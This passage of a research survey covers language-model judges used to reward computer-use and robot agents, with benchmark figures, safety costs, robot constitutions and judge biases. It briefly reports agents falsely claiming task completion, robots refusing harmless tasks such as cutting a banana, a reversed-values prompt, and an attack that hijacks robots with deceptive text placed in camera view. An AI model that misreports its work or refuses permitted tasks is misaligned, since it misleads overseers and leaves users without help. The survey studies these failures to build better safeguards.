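|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 45.3% | 46.1% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.6% | 51.7% | 54.7% |

AndroidWorld's built-in checks produced these scores, so the agents' improvement wasn't limited to their own judge's ratings. With 1,024 training tasks, the smaller agent reached 55.6%.

Li and colleagues tested filtering separately, on 15,110 recorded attempts. Training agents to imitate all the attempts made them worse, but training them to imitate only those that OS-Themis accepted raised success by 6.9 percentage points for the smaller agent and 5.0 for the larger one. Both gains were larger than those from two other filters. So a judge that wrongly accepts some failed attempts can still make a bad data set useful.

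### Looking beyond the recording

Screenshots, like captions, can omit what the judge needs, such as whether a program saved a file. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes VAGEN, a judge that can gather more evidence when it needs to. VAGEN starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions, from which a language model has removed the agent's plans and interpretations. If that isn't enough, it opens earlier screenshots. If it still can't decide, it runs commands or clicks through the application. For instance, it can check whether an agent bought a book by opening the list of orders, which takes fewer steps than finding and buying the book.

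VAGEN's measured precision depended on whether the labels came from people or test scripts. On 361 OSWorld-Verified attempts by an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, its precision was 94.0% against human labels but 79.2% against the benchmark's scripts. The published figures imply that people counted about 66% of the attempts as successes, while the scripts counted 56%. Even after XLANG's repairs to the benchmark, many of VAGEN's apparent false positives were successes that the scripts had missed.

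Precision alone is hard to interpret because it depends partly on how often the agent fails. In the same figures, VAGEN's precision against human labels was lower for the weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, at 88.5%. But VAGEN accepted only about 5% of that agent's failures, compared with 12% of the stronger agent's. Its precision was lower because the weaker agent had many more failures that could be mistaken for successes.

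Cui and colleagues then trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on 6,000 synthetic tasks with 16 attempts each. Its success rate on OSWorld-Verified rose from 22.4% to 34.3% with VAGEN's rewards and to 30.5% with those of ProRe, another judge that investigates the environment. All the other judges they tried also led to some improvement, including one that saw only the final screenshot, so judges don't have to be excellent to help, at least over a training run of this length.

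*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds explicit rules about evidence. Its judge explores the application to find where notes or settings are stored before writing the rubric. The software labels each piece of evidence as attested, such as a saved file, or asserted, such as the agent's statement that it saved the file. Asserted evidence alone cannot satisfy a requirement, a rule that addresses judges' tendency to accept the agent's claims. In live environments, VeriCUA rejected about 80% of false claims of completion.

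VeriCUA can also abstain. It reached a decision on 82% of attempts in AndroidWorld, 78% in OSWorld and 70% in ScienceBoard, a set of tasks with scientific software. If abstentions count as rejections, its false positive rates were 7.7%, 13.9% and 5.4%. A judge that made one pass over the recorded screenshots had rates of 15.4%, 27.9% and 24.8%. Abstaining works well for filtering, since the undecided attempts can be dropped. In live training, counting them as failures would penalize some successful attempts. VeriCUA missed 40% of the successes in ScienceBoard, partly because it abstained on some of them. Sun, Yu and colleagues measured the verdicts but didn't train an agent on them.

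A judge often lacks the access it needs to inspect the machine directly. For a recorded attempt, VeriCUA has only the screenshots, the list of actions and sometimes the page's structure. On a live shopping site, the judge might see an order page but not the seller's database.

### Correct, efficient and with consent

One of the largest practical uses of these judges is the training of Microsoft's Fara-1.5 web agents. In Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), *Fara-1.5*, an agent based on GPT-5.4 attempts the tasks, and smaller models learn to imitate the attempts that pass three separate checks:

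- Correctness: on live websites, the Universal Verifier's process score has to be at least 0.8.
- Efficiency: a judge looks for loops and unnecessary clicks and has to rate the attempt at least 4 out of 5.
- Consent: the agent has to pause and ask the user wherever it should.

The consent check starts with a language model deciding whether the user authorized the irreversible step, whether the request includes all the details of the task, and whether the user supplied the necessary personal information. This gives eight possible cases, each with its own expected behavior. If a user asks for a standard room from December 20 to 25 without giving permission to book, the agent should fill in what it knows, ask for anything missing, and then ask for permission before submitting. If the user supplies everything and adds "Submit it", the agent should go ahead without pausing. The filter rejects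 any attempt in which the agent takes the irreversible step without the necessary approval.

This question is narrower than whether an attempt had any side effects, which GPT-4o mini judged badly in AgentRewardBench. The classification specifies what kind of pause the judge should look for. Correctness and consent also have to be judged separately, because an agent that books the right room without permission has still completed the task.

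For some tasks, Awadallah and colleagues built copies of websites whose databases they control, such as an email service and a calendar. Software compares the database before and after an agent's attempt, and a language model decides whether the difference is what the user asked for and nothing else. If the agent sends the right email and also deletes another, the deletion appears in the comparison even if no screenshot shows it. Awadallah and colleagues report that the labels produced this way contain fewer errors than the Universal Verifier's.

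Fara-1.5's 9-billion-parameter model completed 63.4% of Online-Mind2Web tasks and its 27-billion-parameter model completed 72.3%, compared with 34.1% for the earlier Fara-7B. The new agents paused before irreversible steps about as often as Fara-7B, although they can now complete such steps with permission. The higher scores can't be attributed to the verifiers alone, because the pipeline also gained a better teacher and new training environments.

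WebJudge, which produced the Online-Mind2Web scores, is lenient. When Rosset and colleagues rescored attempts by Fara-7B, the success rate was 32.2% under WebJudge and 15.8% under the Universal Verifier. On WebTailBench, a set of less common web tasks that uses the stricter rubrics, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 64.5% for process and 32.3% for outcome, compared with 48.8% and 24.1% for Fara-7B. The 9-billion-parameter model improved on both measures, but it still left most of these tasks unfinished, even though its steps were mostly sensible. The filter on live websites may contribute to this, since it accepts attempts on process alone.

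### Which figures can be compared?

The best error rates from 2026 were measured with different agents, tasks and labels. Some of the rates below are approximations calculated from published precision, recall or accuracy.

| Judge | Attempts | Source of the labels | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier | Online-Mind2Web, by Fara-7B | People | 8% | 31% |
| OS-Themis | Five benchmarks, several agents | Benchmark checks | 6% | 18% |
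| VAGEN | OSWorld-Verified, by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | People | 12% | 5% |
| VAGEN | The same attempts | Benchmark checks | 31% | 6% |
| VeriCUA | OSWorld, by Gemini 3 Flash | Benchmark checks | 14% | 29% |
| OS-Shepherd, larger model | OSReward, four families of agents | People | 14% | 15% |

The two rows for VAGEN differ only in the labels, yet its false positive rate more than doubles from one to the other. Comparisons between other rows could be off by as much. The gains in trained agents aren't comparable either, since OS-Themis and VAGEN trained different agents and tested them on different benchmarks. Within each study, though, training with the more accurate judge generally produced the better agent.

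OSReward allows a fairer comparison because Sun, Yu and colleagues ran four judges on its trajectories with the same language model, Gemini 3 Flash. OS-Shepherd's results are for the same trajectories but come from a different model.

| Judge | Accuracy, all attempts | Accuracy, hard attempts |
|---|---|---|
| VeriCUA | 87.2% | 70.4% |
| OS-Shepherd, larger model | 85.6% | 62.7% |
| CUAJudge, a checklist in one query | 83.7% | 63.4% |
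| A single general question | 82.2% | 57.4% |
| OS-Themis | 80.2% | 65.7% |

OS-Themis clearly led on its own benchmark, but on the full set it did worse than the same model asked a single question. Its many steps may suit some models and tasks better than others. VeriCUA did best on both sets, and its accuracy on the hard attempts rose to 73.1% with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The comparison also includes balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. J is twice balanced accuracy minus 1, so VeriCUA with Gemini 3 Flash has a J of 0.73 on the full set and 0.37 on the hard attempts. An agent learning from attempts like the hard ones would get a signal about half as strong as on the full set, and more of its attempts would be like these as it mastered the easy tasks.

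## Can a language model tell a robot what is unsafe?

The judges of web agents mostly had to decide whether an agent had finished its task, and they were much worse at noticing side effects, which can injure someone when the agent is a robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of agents that act in the physical world, describes a benchmark in which robot policies succeeded at more than 90% of their tabletop tasks but behaved unsafely in 18% to 28% of attempts. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, 38% to 56% of the successful attempts broke at least one safety rule, and a judge that rewards only success would give those attempts full reward.

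### Penalties, limits and checks

A designer can use a safety judgment in three places:

- Penalty: the software subtracts points from the reward whenever the agent does something unsafe.
- Cost limit: the software counts unsafe events separately from the reward, and training has to keep the count under a limit.
- Action check: a program examines each planned action and blocks the unsafe ones before the robot carries them out.

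Penalties and cost limits change what the agent learns. An action check can also stop an agent that has learned the wrong thing, but the agent may keep trying the blocked action if it isn't penalized for trying.

With a cost limit, the agent has to solve a constrained problem:

maximize J(π) = E[Σ γ^t r_t] subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ H

Here π is the policy, E is the average over many attempts, c_t is the cost at step t (usually 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise), and H is the limit. A common way to solve this is to combine the two sums into one, called the Lagrangian:

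L(π, α) = J(π) − α (J_C(π) − H), with α ≥ 0

The agent learns to maximize L. Meanwhile, the software raises α a little whenever the average cost is above H and lowers it whenever the average cost is below H. So α acts as a penalty per violation, but training, rather than the designer, sets its size.

Suppose a robot carries dishes to the kitchen for an hour and earns 1 point per trip. The safe route takes 6 minutes. A shortcut takes 3 minutes but passes within reach of a toddler, and the designer subtracts 0.3 points for each close pass. Ten trips by the safe route earn 10 points, and 20 trips by the shortcut earn 20 × (1 − 0.3) = 14, so the robot takes the shortcut and passes the toddler 20 times. With a penalty of 0.6, the shortcut would earn only 8 points and the robot would take the safe route. If someone later raises the reward to 2 points per trip, the shortcut earns 20 × (2 − 0.6)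 = 28 points and the safe route earns 20, so the robot goes back to the shortcut.

With a limit of one close pass per hour and no discounting, the robot can take the shortcut only once an hour on average, however much a trip earns. The multiplier α rises until the shortcut has no advantage, reaching 0.5 when a trip earns 1 point and 1 when it earns 2.

But the limit applies to an average, so a robot that passes the toddler ten times in one hour and never in the next nine still meets it. The agent also breaks the rule while it is learning, which is one reason to train it in a simulator. And the limit covers only violations that the judge detects.

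### Turning a sentence into a cost

Someone usually has to write the cost function as code, which requires knowing every hazard in advance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) introduced HazardWorld, a set of tasks in which the agent gets a written rule. The paper also trained a network to translate the rule into a representation of forbidden states.

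Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, used existing language models instead. GPT-3.5 first condenses a wordy or vague rule into a short statement of what it forbids. A smaller model then compares the embedding of this statement with that of a text description of what the agent observes. Du and colleagues used a similar comparison to reward agents for reaching suggested goals, but here a close match gives the agent a cost of 1. The word "not" has only a weak effect on embeddings, which may help here, because "do not touch lava" has to match a description of touching lava.

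Lou and colleagues tested the method with 20 rules in each of two environments. In a grid based on HazardWorld, the agent collects a ball, a box and a key, and the rule forbids lava, water or grass. In the other environment, a simulated robot drives to a goal while avoiding one of four kinds of hazardous object. On a grid with randomly scattered hazards, the method identified rule violations with 89.8% precision and 98.0% recall. Without brief extra training on pairs of rules, recall was 86.6%.

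Agents trained on these costs followed the rules about as well as agents trained on the true costs, and in some tasks they broke the rules less often. Lou and colleagues suggest that false alarms made the agents avoid some actions that were risky but allowed. Following the rules didn't always reduce the reward. On the random grid, the agents earned more than an agent that ignored the rules, because finishing quickly left less time for violations and also earned more, since rewards shrank over time.

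On a harder grid, full of lava except for one winding path, agents averaged 3.2 violations per episode with the condensing step and 6.8 without it. Lou and colleagues also tried asking GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 directly whether an observation broke the rule. Agents trained on GPT-4's answers gradually learned to collect rewards but did worse than those trained with the matching method, and GPT-3.5's answers were worse still. Current models would probably answer such a simple question much better.

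### Rules about a whole sequence

Some rules depend on what the agent did earlier. If the rule is "after you touch lava, don't step on grass", a description of the agent standing on grass can't show whether it has broken the rule. In *From Text to Trajectory*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a system called TTCT to compare a sentence with the agent's whole trajectory. They recorded an agent acting at random and used software to describe the recordings in template sentences. They then trained one network to represent trajectories and another to represent sentences, so that a trajectory's representation was close to those of the rules the agent had broken.

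A second component assigns smaller costs to earlier steps. Under the rule about lava and grass, touching the lava gets a cost because it makes the grass dangerous, and moving toward the grass afterward gets a small, growing cost. Under a rule where lava takes 3 health points and grass takes 2, lava gets the higher cost.

Dong and colleagues wrote more than 200 rules, including limits on how often the agent may touch something, distances it must keep and health points it must not lose. An attempt ended as soon as the agent broke its rule. The table compares an agent that ignored the rules with agents trained by three algorithms for constrained learning. Violations are the share of attempts in which the agent broke its rule.

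| Task and algorithm | Violations: rules ignored | Violations: true cost | Violations: TTCT | Reward: rules ignored | Reward: true cost | Reward: TTCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, PPO-Lagrangian | 88% | 61% | 28% | 2.55 | 2.71 | 2.70 |
| Grid, CPPO-PID | 88% | 40% | 28% | 2.55 | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| Grid, FOCOPS | 88% | 58% | 48% | 2.55 | 1.53 | 1.52 |
| Robot, PPO-Lagrangian | 32% | 26% | 19% | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
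| Robot, CPPO-PID | 32% | 35% | 11% | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Robot, FOCOPS | 32% | 41% | 10% | 0.23 | −0.63 | 0.02 |

TTCT's costs led to fewer violations than the true cost in every row, although TTCT isn't more accurate than the code that defines the violations, and about a fifth of its alarms were false. Its advantage is that it warns the agent by assigning costs before a violation happens. When Dong and colleagues removed these early costs, violations in the first row rose to 56%, close to the 61% for the true cost.

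Two of the algorithms lost 21% and 40% of the reward on the grid, but they lost just as much with the true cost, so the loss comes from the algorithms and not from using language. Even the best grid agents broke their rule in 28% of attempts, which is far too often for a robot near people.

In both studies, the rule specifies the hazard, so the models only have to detect when the agent breaks the rule and don't have to infer that lava is dangerous.

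### Writing rules for a robot

A home contains more hazards than anyone can list. A robot shouldn't put a soft toy on a hot stove or serve peanuts to someone with an allergy, but few users would think to write either rule. One approach is a "robot constitution", a list of safety rules in plain language that goes into a model's prompt. In Google DeepMind's *AutoRT* (2024), a language model proposes tasks that robots can practice to collect training data, and the proposals are guided by a constitution and checked against it. According to the news site OODA Loop, the rules tell the model to avoid tasks involving people or animals.

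People wrote AutoRT's constitution by hand. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, generated rules from images instead:

1. Gemini 1.5 Pro looks at an ordinary photo of a home or office and suggests a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to a table.
2. An image generator makes the change.
3. Gemini invents situations for the new image, with good and bad instructions for each, and writes rules against the bad ones. One reads, "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".
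4. A merging step goes through thousands of such rules and keeps a rule only if it adds something new and creates no ethical conflict.
5. An amending step imagines a case in which a rule gives the wrong result, rewrites the rule to cover it, and repeats.

For example, one amendment to Asimov's First Law replaces the ban on injuring people with a duty to minimize harm, so that a robot may perform lifesaving surgery.

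The accompanying benchmark, ASIMOV, tests whether a model agrees with people about which instructions are undesirable. Some scenarios come from images and others from reports of injuries treated in US hospitals. Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions under both an ordinary prompt and one that told the model to treat good as bad but still obey its constitution.

| Rules given to Gemini 1.5 Pro | Agreement, ordinary prompt | Agreement, reversed values |
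|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Two lines about being a good person, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The study's headline figure of 84.3% is the average of the two numbers in the last row. With an ordinary prompt, the long constitution improved agreement by only 4 percentage points, and a two-line constitution did slightly better. Even that comparison isn't quite fair, because the model without rules had to answer a vaguer question. The detailed rules mainly helped when the model's own values were unreliable. They were also nearly 300,000 characters long, which is a lot for a robot to process before each action.

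Sermanet and colleagues also had a separate model check commands, such as an order to hit a pedestrian, from a compromised driving system. Several versions of the check, including one with no constitution, caught the unsafe command in all seven situations. But every command in this test was unsafe, so a check that blocked everything would also have scored 100%.

### Physical limits and timing

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder version, ASIMOV-2.0. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely type of injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. They did worse at predicting how an action would change the risk, which is closer to what a robot needs to know. The best score on that task was 74%. The models were also worse at recognizing risks in videos than in text. Claude Opus 4.1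 scored 27 percentage points lower on videos, and GPT-5 scored 40 points lower.

Another part of the benchmark gives the model a physical limit of the robot, such as a maximum load of 10 kilograms per arm, and asks it to point to objects the robot can handle. Models broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. They made the most errors about the shape and type of the gripper. People rarely write about which objects will twist out of a simple clamp, so language models may have had little chance to learn this.

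All these models have since had successors. In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans a robot's actions and passes them to a second model that controls its movements. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report large gains in following physical limits and noticing nearby people. In their tests, the model stopped a humanoid robot when someone came close and resumed work once the area was clear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, at the same time. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the benchmark tests whether an agent refuses tasks that break operating limits, stops the robot after a hardware fault or when a person is too close, keeps infeasible tasks from the movement model, and asks for help with ambiguous instructions. These tests are closer to what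 a robot has to do than questions about photographs are.

### Recognizing a hazard and refusing it

A model can recognize a hazard when asked about it and still carry out the task. *SafeAgentBench* (2024) gave hazardous instructions to simulated household agents built on language models. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) counts 750 tasks in the benchmark, 450 of them hazardous, and *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) quotes the example "Place the bread on the stove and turn it on". The most cautious of nine agents, running on GPT-4, refused only 10% of the detailed hazardous tasks. Another agent, ProgPrompt, refused 7% and produced the hazardous result in 51%. Using a better language model improved the agents' planning but hardly affected their safety awareness.

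On ASIMOV's injury scenarios, by contrast, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people about 91% of the time even without a constitution. The two tests use different instructions, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that an agent planning a task doesn't reliably account for dangers that the same kind of model can recognize. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes a similar result from another benchmark, in which many agents perceived the hazards but didn't plan around them. These results favor a separate judge that only decides whether an action is safe. *EMBGuard* (2026) uses such a judge, a model that receives the planned action and an image of the scene and labels the action safe or unsafe.

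### From answering questions to training agents

The work described so far used safety judgments in quite different ways, and only some of it used them for training.

| Work | Form of the judgment | Source of the standard | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lou and colleagues | Cost with a limit | A written rule | Trained agents in simulation |
| Dong and colleagues | Cost with a limit | A written rule | Trained agents in simulation |
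| Jindal and colleagues | Penalty | Objects that people marked in images | Trained a model to point at safe objects |
| *AutoRT* | Filter on proposed tasks | Rules written by hand | Chose tasks for collecting robot data |
| Sermanet and colleagues | Check on an instruction | Rules written by a model | Tested against human labels |
| *EMBGuard* | Check on a planned action | A model's view of the scene | Screens actions |

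The penalty in the third row came from boxes that people had drawn around forbidden objects, not from a language model's judgment. Jindal and colleagues first trained a robotics model on 200 pairs of images and physical limits, with worked examples that listed each object and whether it was allowed. They then used a round of reinforcement learning to penalize the model whenever it pointed inside one of the boxes. The resulting model broke the limits less often than any other they tested, with no significant loss of pointing accuracy. The improvement came from both steps together, so it doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

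In these studies, the agents learned from explicit rules or human labels, while researchers mostly used the models' common sense about danger as a filter or tested it. Choi and colleagues' 2022 work, which built rewards from a language model's safe-or-unsafe answers, is an early exception. None of the more recent robot studies trained an agent on verdicts based on a constitution and measured whether the agent caused fewer accidents.

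### Missed hazards and false alarms

In training, a judge's errors change how much a cost limit protects people. If the judge's precision and recall stay fixed, the average number of real violations that the limit allows is

H × precision / recall

With Lou and colleagues' figures, a limit of 10 flagged steps allows about 9 real violations. If recall were 50% instead, it would allow 18. If the judge always misses one kind of hazard, such as a hot pan, no limit will stop the robot from handing hot pans to children, because those steps are never flagged.

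A language model that judges safety from captions is likely to miss hazards the captions leave out. Lou and colleagues generated their observations from templates, so the text always named the terrain. In a real kitchen, the caption "the robot puts the pan on the counter" may leave out that the pan is hot and within a child's reach. An image can show the child but may not show the heat, and images rarely show how much a box weighs. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of a robot that is told in text to deliver the cake on its back when the package is a bomb. Safety rules cannot help a model that has only this text to judge from, because the text is false.

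Other harms develop over time. *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (2025) describes a robot that completes the task "cook some food" but leaves a fire hazard behind. The paper therefore defines safety to cover both every action and the final state. An action check can block a dangerous step, but it can't make the robot take a missing one, such as turning off the stove. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) similarly criticizes checks that block actions, because they halt the task and do poorly when the instruction is harmless and the danger appears later. A cost can penalize a missing step if the judge receives the whole sequence, but TTCT became slightly less accurate on very long trajectories.

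A warning must also come in time to be useful. In ASIMOV-2.0's videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment to prevent an injury was within half a second of people's answer only 56% of the time. Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on a robot, generally did worse on the benchmark.

False alarms cause less harm but can make a robot useless. In a live demonstration, Sermanet and colleagues' system refused to let someone cut a banana because it classified the banana as fragile. Another generated rule barred the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision, which might suit a hospital but would trap a household robot in one room. Asking a model to reason about safety can also reduce how much it gets done, as *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reports for a benchmark of 161 household scenarios.

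Under a cost limit, false alarms matter more as the agent improves. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, an attempt with 1,000 harmless steps produces about 10 false alarms, which use up a limit of 10 even if the agent does nothing unsafe. The multiplier α then keeps rising until the agent avoids whatever triggers the alarms, even if that means leaving the dishes on the table.

### Keeping the force limits

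One reply to these problems is that a language model shouldn't be the only safeguard. Industrial robots already have speed and force limits and systems that prevent collisions, and a language critic can be added to them. Google DeepMind takes this approach with Gemini Robotics 1.5, which, according to The Robot Report, reasons about safety before acting and can trigger systems on the robot itself, such as collision avoidance. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier. It also warns that the feature that stops a robot when people enter its work area is not a guaranteed safety-rated system.

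Other safety layers, such as force limits, can compensate for the critic's errors when the hazard is a collision. A motor too weak to break a bone is safer even if the critic fails to detect the person in front of it. But a robot can serve peanuts to someone with an allergy or hand a child hot coffee without exceeding any force limit. The critic may be the only safeguard against such hazards, with nothing else to catch its errors.

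*ARC* (2026) argues that ASIMOV-Agentic is necessary but insufficient, because it tests a model and doesn't settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. Sermanet and colleagues propose a physically separate "safety brain" that would check every instruction between the main model and the robot's body, but they haven't built it. Even on separate hardware, the two models could make the same mistakes, since both might rely on the same camera. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes an attack that hijacks robots by placing deceptive text where their cameras will see it. Such text might fool both models, but it wouldn't change a force limit built into the motors.

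## Which human assumptions and biases does the reward inherit?

Language models learn from human writing, so a judge's answers reflect people's assumptions about how the world works and what matters. Some of those assumptions are the reason to use a judge, and others push the agent away from what the user wants.

### What people bring to an unfamiliar game

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much such assumptions help human players. They built a browser game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and enemies. They then made versions that looked different but kept the same layout and rules. They recruited 120 new players for each version and did not tell them the goal.

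| Version of the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Plain colored blocks in place of objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Swapped meanings, such as coins in place of enemies | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All visual knowledge about objects masked | 20 minutes | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When plain blocks replaced the objects, only 42 of the 120 players did. Objects with misleading, swapped meanings slowed people down more than plain blocks did.

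A reinforcement learning agent starts without this knowledge. On a smaller version of the game, an agent with a novelty bonus did about equally well with normal objects, plain blocks and decoys. In another simple game, people needed about 3,000 actions and the agent needed about 4 million.

A judge can supply some of the missing knowledge, and Du and colleagues cite this study as part of the motivation for ELLM. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (Sharony, Jurgenson and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on a judge. A vision-language model scored short clips of an agent's play, and the agent replayed the high-scoring clips more often while learning. The researchers swapped the pictures of important objects or replaced them with noise, but only in the clips the judge viewed. The agent's observations stayed the same, yet it learned much more slowly. With noise, it did no better than an agent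 using a standard replay method without a language model. The scores affected only which clips the agent replayed, so a wrong score could waste practice but couldn't make a failure count as a success.

Motif's agents show that a judge can also supply human preferences. NetHack's score gives points for killing the pet, and a dead pet can't take kills that would have earned the agent points. Motif's usual prompt recommends a high score and doesn't mention pets. Yet the agents that Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues trained on Motif's reward alone killed their pets far less often than agents trained on the score, although the rate varied widely between runs. Most players would spare the pet, so the judge's assumption brought the agents closer to what people want than following the prompt literally would have.

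### Random errors and constant preferences

To see when a judge's assumptions cause harm, it helps to split its answer into three parts:

judged reward = intended reward + random error + systematic bias

Random error varies from one judgment to the next and averages zero. Systematic bias is the average error for a particular kind of behavior.

Suppose an agent negotiates by email and can send short or long offers. Short offers are worth 0.7 to the user and long ones 0.6. The judge's random errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. After n emails of each kind, the difference between the two average rewards has a standard deviation of

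0.5 × √(2/n)

With 100 emails of each kind, this is 0.07, less than the true difference of 0.1. Suppose the judge also adds 0.2 to the score of every long email. The averages then converge to 0.7 for short emails and 0.8 for long ones.

| Emails of each kind | Chance that short emails score higher, random error only | With 0.2 added to long emails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 44% |
| 100 | 92% | 8% |
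| 10,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

With more experience, the judge's random errors average out, but a bias toward one kind of email makes the agent more certain of the wrong choice. If the judge added 0.2 to its scores for both kinds, the agent would still choose correctly.

Random errors can become permanent if the software stores the language model's answers. ONI's lookup table, for example, keeps one label per message, so a single error recurs whenever that message appears. A reward model trained on many labels can average out isolated errors, but not a consistent preference, which looks the same as any other pattern in the labels.

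### When the familiar answer is wrong

A judge may rely on the usual version of a situation instead of the one in the prompt. Kwon and colleagues tested this by scrambling well-known two-player games so that familiar choices led to unfamiliar payoffs, all of which the prompt listed. Stating the user's goal raised labeling accuracy by 48 percentage points in the usual games but only 36 in the scrambled ones. Kwon and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 had seen the standard games in its training data.

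*Code over Words* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used a harsher test, the puzzle game Baba Is You, where players change the rules by moving words around to form statements such as "Lava is Safe". It compared the probability that a language model gave to a continuation following the stated rule with the probability it gave to one following common sense. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 favored common sense by 0.18, more than the 8-billion-parameter version did. When the rules were written as code, the larger model favored the stated rule by 0.29. A larger judge may therefore be worse at accepting an odd rule in plain English, at least among these older models.

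Stating the rule in words is sometimes enough to override an inherited assumption, as it was for Wordle's altered color codes. These codes are arbitrary, which may make them easier to override than the idea that lava burns.

Other work varies the names instead of the rules:

- *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that QwQ-32B's accuracy on a renamed block-stacking puzzle ranged from 5% to 47%. The model did worst when the new names suggested reversible actions or another coherent activity, such as gardening.
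- *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) uses text games with counterintuitive rules, where a large enemy may require a small weapon. Qwen3.5-27B did slightly better with meaningless syllables than with ordinary words on one family of tasks, and about equally well on another.
- *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) found only a mild loss when it obscured the terms in 35 games, and the original names worked best.

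Familiar names seem to help models when the game matches the names' usual meaning and hurt when it doesn't, as they did for the players in Dubey and colleagues' study. But in all of these tests the models made predictions, solved problems or played games. None of the tests involved training an agent on a judge's rewards in a world where common sense misleads.

An agent that is itself a language model also has assumptions of its own, which even a correct reward may not change. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small models from scratch on games in which a key usually opens a chest. The key works 80% of the time, but occasionally the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, works. If a fraction ν of locks have changed, the probability that this one has changed after k failures is

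π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2^k)

With ν = 0.05, this rises from 5% to 21% after one failure and 57% after two, at which point the agent should switch to the hammer. The researchers then trained the models further, with a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time and 0 otherwise. When the original games showed the switch after two failures in 1 of 23 decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups of attempts learned to switch. When they showed it in at most 1 of 232 decisions, none of 90 runs did. Training even lowered the small probability of trying the hammer, because the key kept earning rewards.

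With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that none had learned before. This is direct evidence from trained agents, though the models were tiny and the world was artificial. Even an accurate judge can't reward an unfamiliar solution that the agent almost never tries.

### Where does the vase belong?

Some disagreements have no answer that is right for everyone. In Housekeep, the correct places for objects came from a survey of people. Du and colleagues' judge accepted putting a vase on the living-room table, which was incorrect according to the survey, and rejected putting a pan in the living-room cabinet, which was correct. Du and colleagues consider both judgments reasonable.

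The Housekeep benchmark still counts them as errors. A robot that learned to put the vase on the table would lose points, though its owner might prefer it there. Whether the judge is biased depends on whose preferences define the intended reward, since a crowd's average can differ from what one household wants. Either way, if the judge always rejects the cabinet, the robot never earns a reward for putting the pan there, much as ELLM's agents never earned one for a wood pickaxe.

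The trained agents' scores can't show which answer was better, because Du and colleagues scored the agents against the same survey. A test with real households would require asking each one where its things belong.

### Order, length and authorship

Judges also respond to how an answer is presented. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes that reordering two answers can change a judge's choice and that judges tend to favor long sentences. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) adds that they prefer certain sentiments. Most of this evidence comes from judging text, so how much it matters for agents depends on how the judgments become rewards.

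A preference for whichever message comes first is fairly harmless in Motif. The software draws pairs at random, so each message should come first about half the time, and the preference makes differences between messages harder to detect without consistently favoring any of them. Random ordering doesn't cancel out a preference for long messages, because it favors the same messages in either position.

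Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues noticed such a preference when they inspected Motif's rewards, and they warn that it may make the reward worse, but they didn't measure its effect on the agents. Length wasn't the only factor, since one of the least rewarded messages was a long one that lets the player off with a spanking and a warning. A longer message can also report more events, which would justify part of the preference. The evidence of harm is better for agents that write, such as Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman's dialogue model, which gave long, overly accommodating replies.

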